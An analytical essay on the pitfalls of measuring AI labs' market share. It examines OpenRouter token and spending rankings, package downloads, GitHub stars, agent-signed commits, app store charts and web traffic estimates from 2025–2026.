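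Survey respondents' plans are hard to check afterwards. Two-thirds of the companies in Plumb's article intended to change their agent platform within a year, but later results from VentureBeat's tracker can't show how many did, because its sample changes between waves.

Some buyers may soon be unable to say which lab they use. Tetrate, which sells routing software, offers a setting that automatically picks a model for each request. Its co-founder Varun Talwar told VentureBeat that some customers no longer care which model they get. An executive at a company that uses this setting could name the router in a survey, but only the router's records would show whether the work went to Anthropic, OpenAI or another lab.

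## API traffic, downloads and code traces

A routing service can tell which model handled a request even when its customer can't. A developer uses one OpenRouter account to send requests, each naming a model. OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs that model, returns the answer, and records the time, the model and the number of tokens. It publishes totals every day. Unlike survey results, these totals don't depend on anyone's memory or on the wording of a question. But they cover only customers who use a router, and most AI spending doesn't go through one.

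### What a router misses

OpenRouter's rankings cover only requests sent through OpenRouter. They leave out a bank that sends its requests straight to Anthropic under a contract, a firm that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, a person using the ChatGPT app, and a company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) lists much the same gaps and warns against reading the figures as global market share. The rankings also omit requests that customers choose to keep private.

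OpenRouter's data can make even a very popular tool look small. In early 2026, its *AI Model Rankings* listed the apps that used the most tokens, among those that had agreed to take part. Claude Code came sixth with 20 billion, behind Kilo Code, another coding tool, with 99.7 billion, and Janitor AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters, with 35.7 billion. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, so the list included only the few users who had connected it to OpenRouter instead.

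Spending gives a rough idea of how much usage OpenRouter's data misses. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter traffic earned Anthropic and two Amazon services that sell Claude about $4.6 million on 26 August, or $1.7 billion at a yearly rate. Anthropic's annualised revenue for July was $65 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. OpenRouter therefore accounted for less than 3% of Anthropic's sales. A similar calculation for OpenAI gives 3% to 4%. Anthropic also told investors that 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, and customers of that size have good reason to negotiate directly.

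OpenRouter looks much bigger when measured in tokens. In late October, its ten most used models processed about 121 trillion tokens in a week. Google's direct API handled 22 billion a minute in the second quarter, or about 222 trillion a week. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter's total for all models reached 210 trillion, close to Google's second-quarter figure. Google's volume had roughly tripled in the year before that quarter, so it has probably grown since. The two totals also overlap, because requests to Gemini through OpenRouter can end up at Google's API.

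OpenRouter's share of the market has changed quickly too. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it was processing just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API. Its weekly volume then grew 29-fold in a year. A lab's share of OpenRouter's traffic could therefore change because of which customers joined, even if no existing customer switched.

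### A "representative lens"

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of OpenRouter's traffic in *State of AI*, a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They called the platform "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics" because of its global scale and diversity, with millions of users and over half of its usage outside the United States.

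A large, diverse sample isn't necessarily representative, as the vaccine surveys showed. The study's limitations section makes a narrower claim, describing the data as a partial view from one platform that excludes company use, locally run models and closed internal systems. Leaving out company use is a particular problem when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

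The study's most surprising finding was that roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens used by open models, whose files anyone can download. Roleplay includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. Programming came second, at roughly 15% to 20%. The team suggested that people choose open models for fiction partly because these models have fewer content filters. If so, a rise in an open model's token count could reflect the growth of a character-chat site rather than adoption by companies.

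Chinese open models had a different mix of uses, with about 33% for roleplay and 39% for programming and technology combined. Two open models with equal token counts could therefore be used for quite different tasks.

The researchers who studied OpenRouter's traffic couldn't read the prompts. Instead, OpenRouter used an automatic classifier to label about 0.25% of them, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The labeled prompts came from users who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount, so price-sensitive users are probably overrepresented. The study also defines "roleplay" inconsistently. One version includes adult content in that category, while the web version lists adult content separately.

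OpenRouter's data also don't cover models that people run on their own machines. Small open models, which are the easiest to run this way, lost share on OpenRouter during the study, but Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledged that total use of these models might have grown.

A second router can show whether a trend is limited to OpenRouter. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs one called AI Gateway. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of AI Gateway's tokens in August 2026. On OpenRouter, their share had been about a third in late 2025. Both services show that open models are popular with developers who use routers, but not whether they are equally popular with companies that buy directly from a lab. Those companies may well prefer closed models.

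### Tokens, requests and dollars

In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek's models received 26.5% of text requests on OpenRouter, OpenAI's 18.5% and Anthropic's 5.5%. The table compares those shares with token counts and with Vantage's estimates for 27 November. The November estimates cover only the labs' own computers, so they leave out Claude models that run on Amazon's.

| Lab | Tokens in the weekly top ten, late October | Share of requests, week of 19 October | Share of tokens as a host, 27 November | Share of billings as a host, 27 November |
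|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 52.8 trillion | 26.5% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI | 9.0 trillion | 18.5% | 4.9% | 26.4% |
| Anthropic | 8.2 trillion | 5.5% | 1.7% at most | 17.0% |

DeepSeek leads by a wide margin on tokens but comes last of the three on billings, mostly because its tokens are cheaper. Dividing Vantage's billings by its token counts gives about $4 per million tokens for OpenAI and 16 cents for DeepSeek, a 25-fold difference.

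OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on tokens in the top ten, although OpenAI received more than three times as many requests. Each had only one model in that top ten, so their other models may explain part of the difference. Request counts also don't reflect size, so a request to sort an email counts the same as one to find a fault in a large program.

Jev, from the small AI company TypeSafe, is an extreme example of how a model can be the most frequently used on the platform and still earn very little. Jev models return a choice, a score or a probability instead of text, so other software can use them for quick decisions. In the October week, one version of Jev received 603 million short requests, more than any other single model. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) lists its price as about 4 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

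Token counts have the opposite bias, because they favour long requests. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter contained over 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. Input therefore makes up more than nine-tenths of the tokens counted in the rankings. Coding agents send a lot of it, since they typically resend the earlier conversation at every step.

Ranking models by token use can reward a worse model. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to what it sends next time. A good model that finishes the job in 10 steps reads 245,000 tokens in total, while a weaker model that needs 20 steps reads 590,000. The weaker model gets 2.4 times the credit for the same result.

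OpenRouter acknowledges most of this. In September, its *LLM Rankings* page noted that models differ in how wordy they are and how they divide text into tokens, and that its rankings "measure adoption, not quality". The page also ranked models for particular tasks by share of spending.

OpenRouter has also changed how it describes its market share chart. In early 2026 it said the chart compared "token share", but in October it said the chart counted requests. The chart itself may have changed, or only the description did. An analyst comparing a lab's share in the earlier chart with its share in October could have mistaken a change of unit for a gain or loss of customers. The 2025 study is also inconsistent about units. In its text, Anthropic has more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, but in the chart's caption the same quantity is a share of requests. The chart also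 leaves out Elon Musk's company xAI, which was heavily used and had given its models away for a time, and this omission raises every other lab's share.

### Who led on spending in November

Spending is closer to revenue than tokens or requests are, so it should be the most useful of the three for judging commercial standing, but no lab had a clear lead on it in November.

Vantage's ranking of hosts gives OpenAI a 26.4% share and Anthropic 17.0%. Amazon also hosts Claude models, and adding its two services would raise Anthropic's share to 29.4%. Adding Microsoft's cloud, which sells OpenAI's models, would raise OpenAI's share to 28.4%. These totals are rough because both clouds also sell other companies' models, and the gap between them is too small to establish which lab was ahead.

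Two days later, on Sunday 29 November, Google passed Anthropic in users' spending on OpenRouter. 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google took 51.5% of the combined spending on the two companies' models, up more than ten percentage points in a week, after releasing its Gemini 4 Neon model that month. It adds that Google was already ahead of OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with Vantage's estimates, in which OpenAI was the largest host by a wide margin. OpenRouter's figures are more trustworthy because it knows what it charged, whereas Vantage works from observed tokens, prices and an assumed mix of models.

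Still, 29 November was a single day at the end of the American Thanksgiving weekend. If companies make up more of Anthropic's customers than of Google's, their days off would have lowered Anthropic's share without any of them switching. Data from a few ordinary working weeks would be a much better test. OpenRouter's head of insights attributed Gemini's gain to its performance on complex coding tasks and said price played a limited part. This may be right, but a new model also attracts people who only want to try it.

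Growth in token use has become a poor guide to growth in spending. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, but spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the previous four, while spending hardly changed. A lab whose token use grew at the platform's average rate over that period might not have earned any more.

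OpenRouter also publishes a measure of how strongly customers respond to price cuts. At a value of 1, price cuts leave total spending unchanged because customers buy enough extra tokens to offset the lower prices. The measure was 5.5 for the second quarter and 1.2 for the fourth, up to mid-November. If it drops below 1, falling prices will reduce total spending even as token use rises.

In the 2025 study, by contrast, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that study compared different models, and expensive models are usually better. People may use an expensive model heavily because of its quality, which hides how they would respond if the same model became cheaper. The 2026 figures follow prices over time, so they are more relevant to a lab considering a price cut.

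### Free and unnamed models

A lab can raise its token count quickly by making a model free. Free versions of two models were in OpenRouter's weekly top ten in late October. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from a Chinese lab, came fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia, came eighth with 5.5 trillion. Together they made up 15% of the top ten's tokens.

Labs also test models on OpenRouter under invented names before they release them. One of these, Ox Alpha, appeared in August and was free for a limited time. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) reports that by the end of the week, after three days of availability, it had processed 11.6 trillion tokens, level with the most used DeepSeek model. Ox Alpha accounted for more than half of the platform's growth that week. On 26 August, Vantage recorded 4 trillion tokens for unnamed models, the most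 of any category, and estimated the billings at zero. By its figures, about 28% of all tokens that day went to hosts that earned nothing from them.

Another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, arrived on 23 September and came third in its first week with 13.9 trillion tokens. Outsiders tried to identify it by sending it 50 pieces of text and checking the token count for each. Labs divide text into tokens differently, so these counts can help identify a model's maker. The counts matched those of MiniMax's models on all 50, and some developers guessed that Space Bunny was an early version of M3.1 Flash. The test can't prove this, since one lab can copy another's way of dividing text. But by late October, Space Bunny had dropped out of the weekly top ten, and the free M3.1 Flash had entered it with growth of more than 999%.

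If the guess was right, a ranking of labs would have shown MiniMax gaining a great deal of use within weeks, even though much of that use had only been relabeled. Before the relabeling, OpenRouter listed the tokens under "stealth" and credited them to no lab.

Rankings can be similarly misleading when a lab releases a new version of a model. In the late October ranking, use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 41% while use of a newer version rose by 382%. In August, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash fell eight places in the week that Gemini 3.7 Flash entered the ranking. Neither lab was necessarily losing customers, since many had probably moved to its newer model. Adding up usage across each lab's models would avoid the problem, but the published lists include only the most used models.

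The unnamed remainder also affects the most repeated claim about these data, that Chinese models are ahead of American ones. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7 September. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 61.2 trillion to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones, which leaves 44 trillion in neither total. It is unlikely but possible that nearly all of those went to American models, which would have put the United States slightly ahead. By the week to 22 November, the Chinese models in the top nine had 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, more than half, so their lead no longer depended on the remainder.

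That lead is real on OpenRouter, where only one Chinese model had been in the top nine a year earlier. It shows that developers who use a router send a lot of work to cheap Chinese models. Yicai Global also notes that Chinese labs have struggled to make money from the traffic.

Buying a high rank wouldn't cost much. In late October, nine trillion tokens in a week was enough for fifth place. DeepSeek's tokens seem to have earned 16 cents per million in November. At that price, a lab could send itself nine trillion tokens for about $1.4 million, and most of the money would come back as revenue. There is no sign that any lab has done this. Giving a model away has the same effect on the ranking and is a normal way to launch a product.

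### Downloads and stars

Programmers install many tools from public package registries, which publish download counts. The largest JavaScript registry, npm, hosts both Claude Code and Codex. It counts a download each time its servers deliver a package file, whether a person or an automated program requested it.

Many downloads come from automated systems. Many companies have servers that rebuild and test their software after every change, often installing each tool from scratch. If a company with 50 programmers runs 400 such builds a day, and each build installs a coding agent, npm will record 2,800 downloads a week. If the 50 programmers each installed the agent once on their own computers, they would add 50 downloads in total. Frequent updates also inflate the count. A tool that updates itself every working day can record five downloads a week for one user, while a tool that updates monthly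 records about one a month.

A change of installer can make download counts understate a tool's use. Anthropic first distributed Claude Code through npm but later began recommending its own installer, and npm doesn't count installations made that way. Claude Code's npm downloads could therefore fall while its use was growing.

The main reason to doubt the 2026 claim that Codex had passed Claude Code in downloads is that Codex users may have been more likely to install it through npm. The npm counts could be correct and still be weak evidence of which tool had more users. Bratton wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies had moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, and that its dominance was "proving hard to shake". The JetBrains surveys also found that Codex was growing, so a rise in its downloads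 probably reflected some real growth, but the download count can't show how much.

GitHub stars are even weaker evidence. A star is a public bookmark that anyone with a free account can give a project without installing it. People tend to star a project when they first hear of it and rarely remove the star later, so the total mostly reflects past attention.

Some stars are also for sale. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave a star or two and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, with a sharp increase in 2024. Some of these may be genuine, because a real person can also open an account, star one project and lose interest.

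Most of the projects with fake stars were short-lived and spread malware or tried to steal passwords. Among the rest, AI projects were one of the most common types. The fake stars helped a project attract real ones for less than two months, and after that they seemed to hurt it. A well-known lab would gain little from buying fake stars. They are a bigger problem for anyone who uses stars to spot promising new AI tools, since a small project needs only a few hundred to look like it's growing quickly.

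### Commits signed by agents

Code can show which agent helped write it. Some agents name themselves as co-author in a commit, which is a saved set of changes to a project. Others leave a characteristic branch name, which labels a separate line of work, or a file of instructions in the project. These traces are better evidence of use than a download because they show that the agent did some work.

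In *Agentic Much?*, published in January 2026, Romain Robbes and colleagues searched 129,134 GitHub projects for such traces. They estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted coding agents, a high share for tools that had mostly come out within the previous year. Adoption extended across old and new projects, large organisations and many programming languages. This is good evidence that coding agents had spread widely, but it is much harder to compare one agent with another using the same traces.

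*AIDev*, by Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan, covers 932,791 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) that five coding agents had produced by the summer of 2025. Codex accounted for 814,522 of them, or 87%, and Claude Code for 5,137, or 0.55%. Yet in JetBrains' January 2026 survey, about six times as many developers used Claude Code at work as used Codex.

The six months between them can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The two tools worked differently. Codex had a version that ran on OpenAI's servers and submitted its work as pull requests, from branches whose names began with "codex". Claude Code mostly ran on the programmer's own computer, and the programmer then submitted the work as usual. The researchers could identify Claude Code's work only if the pull request still contained its standard credit line. Their search could therefore find almost all of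 Codex's pull requests but often missed Claude Code's.

Users can also switch the signature off, perhaps because an open-source project refuses AI-written code or because they don't want a manager to know they used AI. Suppose two agents each write 1,000 commits, and users keep the signature on 90% of the first agent's commits but only 30% of the second's. Counting signatures would give 900 commits for the first and 300 for the second. If the second agent's maker then made the signature harder to remove, its count could triple with no change in actual use.

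Instruction files have a similar weakness. CLAUDE.md points to Claude Code, but several agents, including Codex, read AGENTS.md, so that file doesn't show which one a project uses. All these traces also come from public projects. Companies keep most of their code private, so the counts leave out the customers who matter most for revenue.

Signed commits are most useful for tracking one agent while its signature and default settings stay the same. Even then, a rise in commits may not mean a rise in users, because one person running ten agents at once can produce more commits than a whole team did before.

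### Tokens used for show

Employees sometimes have a reason to use more tokens than they need. In April 2026, The Information reported that Meta had an internal leaderboard ranking employees by how many tokens they used, and that some had kept agents running for hours to improve their rank. The report doesn't establish how common this is at other companies, or what share of Meta's tokens were used only to climb the leaderboard.

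Wasted tokens, unlike fake stars, bring the lab revenue. If a company's staff leave Claude running all night, Anthropic's revenue rises along with its token count, so an analyst could still use tokens to estimate that quarter's revenue. But the tokens wouldn't show that the staff find Claude useful or that the revenue will last. Bratton reports that costs for Anthropic's customers surged after Anthropic moved to charging by usage, which gives their finance departments a strong reason to stop rewarding employees for using more tokens.

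OpenRouter's rankings would miss most of this activity, since a company of Meta's size is likely to buy directly from the labs or through a cloud provider. The labs' own announced totals, such as Google's tokens per minute, would include it, but outsiders can't separate it from useful work in those figures.

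## App rankings and web traffic estimates

Most people who use AI don't write software with it, so they leave no trace in router records or signed commits. Outsiders follow them mainly through app store charts and estimates of web traffic. DeepSeek, OpenAI's video app Sora and Claude each reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States between January 2025 and February 2026. Two months after its peak, DeepSeek handled about 4% as many queries as ChatGPT. Less than six months after launching Sora, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, while Claude kept growing.

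### What first place means

Apple and Google don't publish their formulas, but an app's rank on the chart of free apps depends mostly on recent downloads and little on how many people already use it. Suppose one app has 100 million users and gets 50,000 new downloads a day, while a newer one has a million users and gets 80,000. The newer app will rank higher, but at those rates it would need about nine years to catch up in users, even if nobody ever deleted it.

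App stores rank apps separately in each country, and news reports usually quote the American chart. That chart leaves out most ChatGPT users, since India alone has more than twice as many as the United States, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

A rank doesn't show how many downloads an app had, so analytics firms such as Appfigures and Sensor Tower estimate the number. Some developers share their true download counts with these firms. The firms can then work out how downloads fall from one rank to the next and apply the pattern to every other app. A common form for it is

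downloads = a × rank^(−b)

In the formula downloads = a × rank^(−b), a is the number of downloads at rank 1, and b sets how steeply downloads fall below it. Rajiv Garg and Rahul Telang estimated in 2013 that the top paid iPhone app had about 150 times as many downloads as the one ranked 200th, which implies that b was about 0.95. On that curve, the app in second place gets about half as many downloads as the leader, and the app in tenth place about a ninth. The curve is least reliable at the top, because an app in second place must have fewer downloads than the first and more than the third, but nothing limits how far ahead the first can be.

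Sora's launch allows a rough check of app download estimates. Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, said people had downloaded the app a million times in less than five days. Appfigures estimated about 627,000 downloads in the first seven days. Unless Peebles and Appfigures were counting different things, the estimate was more than a third too low.

Estimates of active users come instead from panels of phone users, with the selection problems of any panel.

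### How accurate web traffic estimates are

The best-known estimates of website traffic come from Similarweb. It combines data from internet providers, visitor records that some site owners share, and a panel that it has said includes 400 million people, according to *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022). The paper compared Similarweb's estimates for 86 websites, over the year to August 2020, with figures from Google Analytics, which records visits through code on the site itself.

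Similarweb's estimate of visits was lower for 66 of the sites, higher for 15 and within about 5% for the other five. The study reports an average shortfall of 19.4% for visits and 38.7% for visitors. But its totals, 1.06 billion monthly visits against 1.70 billion, imply a shortfall of 38% for visits, and its totals for visitors imply 47%. The reported averages may be smaller because they count every site equally, regardless of size, though the study doesn't explain them.

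Google Analytics is also inexact. It identifies visitors by cookies, so someone who clears them, or uses both a laptop and a phone, can count as two people. Jansen and colleagues therefore suspect that Similarweb counts visitors to large sites more accurately, but they expect Google Analytics to be better at counting visits.

The test probably overstated Similarweb's accuracy. The team excluded five more sites for which the two sources differed by orders of magnitude. The remaining sites had all given Similarweb access to their Google Analytics accounts, so the company could have tuned its models on the same data the team used to check them. OpenAI may not have shared such data for ChatGPT, so the test may not show how accurate Similarweb's estimates of ChatGPT's traffic are.

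The two sources' visit figures had a correlation of 0.954, and the team concluded that Similarweb is a workable way to rank sites. However, the sites ranged from about 2,000 to 292 million visits a month, so even a twofold error rarely changes their order. Errors matter more between close rivals. If Similarweb understated one site's visits by 38% and overstated another's by 10%, the second would appear to be ahead even if it had only 60% as many visits. Similarweb does make errors in both directions. An earlier Czech study, which the team reviewed, found that Similarweb tended to overstate traffic and was within 30% of the comparison figure for only 49% of 487 sites.

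Free lists of popular websites have a worse record. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) examined four of them. Together the lists contained about 2.82 million sites, but only about 70,000 appeared on all four. The most widely used list came from Alexa, a subsidiary of Amazon. In January 2018, Alexa began basing it on a single day of data without announcing the change, and from then on about half of the million sites on the list were replaced every day.

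Le Pochat and colleagues also tried faking traffic. One page request put a test site in Alexa's top million, and 12 requests took another to rank 370,461. To get a better rank, they paid for Alexa's own analytics service and sent a site up to 16,000 fake requests a day. The site reached rank 28,798, and Alexa classified all of its traffic as real. They didn't test Similarweb. It would take an enormous number of fake visits to visibly change ChatGPT's total, but fewer to promote a new AI company with little real traffic.

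*Toppling Top Lists* (Ruth, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) checked lists of the most popular websites against server records from Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about a quarter of top sites. Of the 1,790 sites it could check in Alexa's top 10,000, 70% belonged in a less popular group. A list that Google compiles from Chrome browser data was much more accurate, but it only sorts sites into broad groups, such as the top 1,000, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or Gemini gets more visits. None of the ten most popular sites used Cloudflare, so the check doesn't cover sites of that size.

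Alexa's website ranking was more accurate at weekends. Ruth and colleagues thought this might be because few office computers had its browser extension. A panel that included few office computers today would probably understate Claude's use more than ChatGPT's, because Anthropic depends heavily on business customers.

### Use that never reaches the website

Even a perfect count of web visits would miss API use. Anthropic's API brings in about 45% of its revenue, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026), and API customers can spend millions without opening claude.ai.

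App data also miss much of Gemini's use, because Google builds it into other products. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's user growth has slowed* reported, using Sensor Tower's data for late 2025, that about twice as many American Android users reached Gemini through the phone's operating system as through the Gemini app. Chatbots and search engines are also becoming harder to separate. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a regular report that put AI use at 76 billion sessions a month in November 2026 but dropped its comparison with search engines as no longer reliable.

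Some website owners judge a chatbot's popularity by how many visitors it sends them. This is unreliable because 95% of clicks out of ChatGPT go to a handful of sites, according to Similarweb data in Jarboe's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026). Even a site as big as Amazon could have wrongly concluded from its own referrals that ChatGPT had stopped growing. In 2026, ChatGPT sent increasing numbers of shoppers to Walmart and Target, but its referrals to Amazon stagnated because Amazon had blocked ChatGPT's web crawlers (*ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*, 2026).

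### The figures from Google's antitrust case

After Google lost a US case about its search monopoly, the 2025 hearings on remedies revealed figures that Google had never published. The Gemini app had 350 million monthly users and 35 million daily users in March 2025, up from 90 million and 9 million in October 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. Press reports also gave Google's estimates for ChatGPT of about 600 million monthly users and 160 million daily users. The judge's opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) added Google's estimates of daily queries for 28 March.

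| March 2025 | ChatGPT (Google's estimate) | Gemini app | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 600 million | 350 million | 1.7 times |
| Daily users | 160 million | 35 million | 4.6 times |
| Queries a day | 1.2 billion | 140 million | 8.6 times |

All three rows compare the same two products in the same month. ChatGPT's lead grows down the table because its users came back more often and sent more queries on the days they used it, which a ranking by monthly users barely reflects. On a typical day, about a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it, compared with a tenth of Gemini's. ChatGPT's daily users sent about 7.5 queries each, while Gemini's sent 4.

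The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* pointed out that Google had a reason to look small in an antitrust case, and that its Gemini figures presumably left out people who use Gemini in search or by voice. Google's figures for ChatGPT were only estimates, although Google has better data than most outsiders. Its estimate of ChatGPT's monthly users is at least possible, since Sam Altman was claiming at least 500 million weekly users at about that time.

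Google's estimate of ChatGPT's queries looks low. OpenAI later reported that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 2.6 billion a day. Google's figure could be right only if messages had more than doubled in under four months while users rose by about 40%. If Google underestimated the queries, ChatGPT's lead was bigger than 8.6 times.

The judge's opinion also includes OpenAI's own December 2024 estimate of the American market, which gave OpenAI about 85%, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%. The opinion doesn't specify whether these were shares of users, visits or something else.

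### Estimates against company figures in 2026

In June 2026, Sensor Tower's data led to headlines such as *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (Monavista Daily, 2026) gives the underlying estimates. ChatGPT had 1.1 billion users and a 46.4% share, Gemini had 662 million and 27.7%, and Claude had 245 million and 10.3%. No other assistant reached 5%.

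Dividing each assistant's number of users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time. The shares therefore seem to come from adding up every assistant's users, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. ChatGPT can lose share on this measure without losing any users. If 100 people all use ChatGPT, and then 60 of them also start using Gemini and 50 also start using Claude, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 48%. Comparing 46.4% with OpenAI's old figure of 85% doesn't show that ChatGPT lost half its market, because the 85% was for the United States and may have measured something else.

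Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini also looks low. If Google's own count rose steadily from 650 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in July 2026, it was roughly 880 million at the end of May, a third more than Sensor Tower's 662 million. Using 880 million instead would raise Gemini's share to about 34% and lower ChatGPT's to about 42%, if the estimates for the other assistants are right.

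The estimate for ChatGPT is harder to check because OpenAI publishes weekly figures. In November 2025, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at roughly 810 million monthly users. OpenAI had reported more than 800 million weekly users a month earlier. Both figures could be correct only if almost everyone who used ChatGPT in a month also used it in any given week, which is unlikely for a product with so many casual users. Sensor Tower's estimate may have left out people who use ChatGPT only in a browser.

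The trend in Sensor Tower's estimate of ChatGPT's monthly users misled people more than the level did, because a temporary slowdown looked lasting. The estimate grew by only about 6% between August and November 2025, and the firm suggested that ChatGPT might be close to saturating its market. By May 2026 the app had passed a billion monthly users, up nearly a quarter in six months, according to Dunya News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026).

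### DeepSeek after January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, its free app was at the top of the American App Store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The news coverage itself gave people a reason to download the app, and many of them probably did so just out of curiosity.

By 28 March, Google estimated that DeepSeek was getting 50 million queries a day. Meta's assistant had over 200 million and xAI's Grok had 75 million, though neither had caused nearly as much alarm. Regulators also affected DeepSeek's downloads. The app disappeared from Italian app stores in January, and South Korea suspended new downloads from February to April, so its rank in those countries could no longer reflect demand.

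Estimates built on Apple's and Google's app charts can miss much of a Chinese lab's home market. Google's app store doesn't operate in mainland China, where Android users get their apps from several local stores.

The decline of DeepSeek's app was also a poor guide to its models, which received more text requests on OpenRouter in October 2026 than OpenAI's did. Developers can build DeepSeek's models into their own products, and people who use those products don't need DeepSeek's app. Anyone who judged the lab by its app's chart position would have overrated it in January 2025 and then dismissed it too soon.

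### Sora's short run

OpenAI launched the Sora app, which makes short videos from written descriptions, on 30 September 2025. It was available only on iPhones in the United States and Canada and required an invitation, but it topped the American App Store chart within days. Some of the downloads came from people who had no invitation and couldn't use the app yet.

Appfigures later estimated that downloads fell by 32% in December and by another 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million, even though OpenAI had released an Android version in November. In March, OpenAI announced it was shutting the app down.

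Sora's rise and fall had little to do with OpenAI's competitive standing. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half between October 2025 and September 2026. Many people want to make funny videos of friends a few times, and a download chart counts them the same way as people who start using an app every day.

### Claude and the Pentagon

Claude's rise in the app rankings in early 2026 began before the event usually credited for it. The app was just outside the US top 100 at the end of January. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked ads in chatbots, and Claude spent much of the month in the top 20.

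Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Claude was first on the American chart the next day. Sensor Tower estimated that 295% more people in the United States deleted the ChatGPT app that day than the day before.

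The jump in deletions doesn't seem to have slowed ChatGPT's growth for long. The app passed a billion monthly users that May, and American visits to ChatGPT's website rose by 48% over a year, according to Jarboe (2026), in *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic*. Even after a fourfold rise in deletions, the people deleting an app can be a tiny fraction of its users. They can also delete it in protest and reinstall it a month later.

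Claude kept much more of its gain than DeepSeek or Sora had. Rijo reported in September 2026 that visits to Claude were up 540%, and that 45% of new users still returned after six months, compared with 25% before. The six-month figure was published in late September, so it covers people who first visited by about March and could include those who arrived during the dispute.

Advertising may have led to more visits than the 0.46% counted as paid traffic, which includes only people who clicked on an ad. Someone who saw the Super Bowl commercial and typed in Claude's address would count as direct traffic, which made up 73.6% of the total.

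It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the growth came from the dispute. Claude Code was spreading quickly through companies in the same months, and people who used Claude at work may have started using it at home. The dispute may also have introduced Claude to many people who then stayed because they liked it, in which case how much of the surge lasted depended on the product's quality.

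Six-month retention would have separated Claude from Sora much better than chart position did, but it takes six months to measure. During the week of the surge, an analyst could have looked at how many new users came back the next day and the day after. App analytics firms estimate this from their panels, though those panels may include few users of a new app.

### Bought installs and protest reviews

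A company can also pay for downloads through services that give people small rewards to install an app, a practice that Apple bans and Google discourages. In 2020, Shehroze Farooqi and colleagues studied these services for Android apps and found campaigns that also paid people to open an account or perform tasks in the app. Such campaigns can inflate estimates of active users as well as downloads. The team's results suggested that the campaigns helped apps climb the charts and helped some developers attract investors.

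At an assumed price of 50 cents per install, 80,000 extra daily downloads would cost $40,000 a day. That is a lot for a small startup but almost nothing for a leading AI lab. There is no sign that DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic bought first place, and in all three cases the news gave people an obvious reason to download the app.

Reviews are at least as easy to distort, and honest ones can mislead too. The United States banned the buying and selling of fake reviews in October 2024. But one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% on the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, and many of them probably came from real people who were angry about the deal, even though the chatbot hadn't changed since the day before.

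## Company spending records

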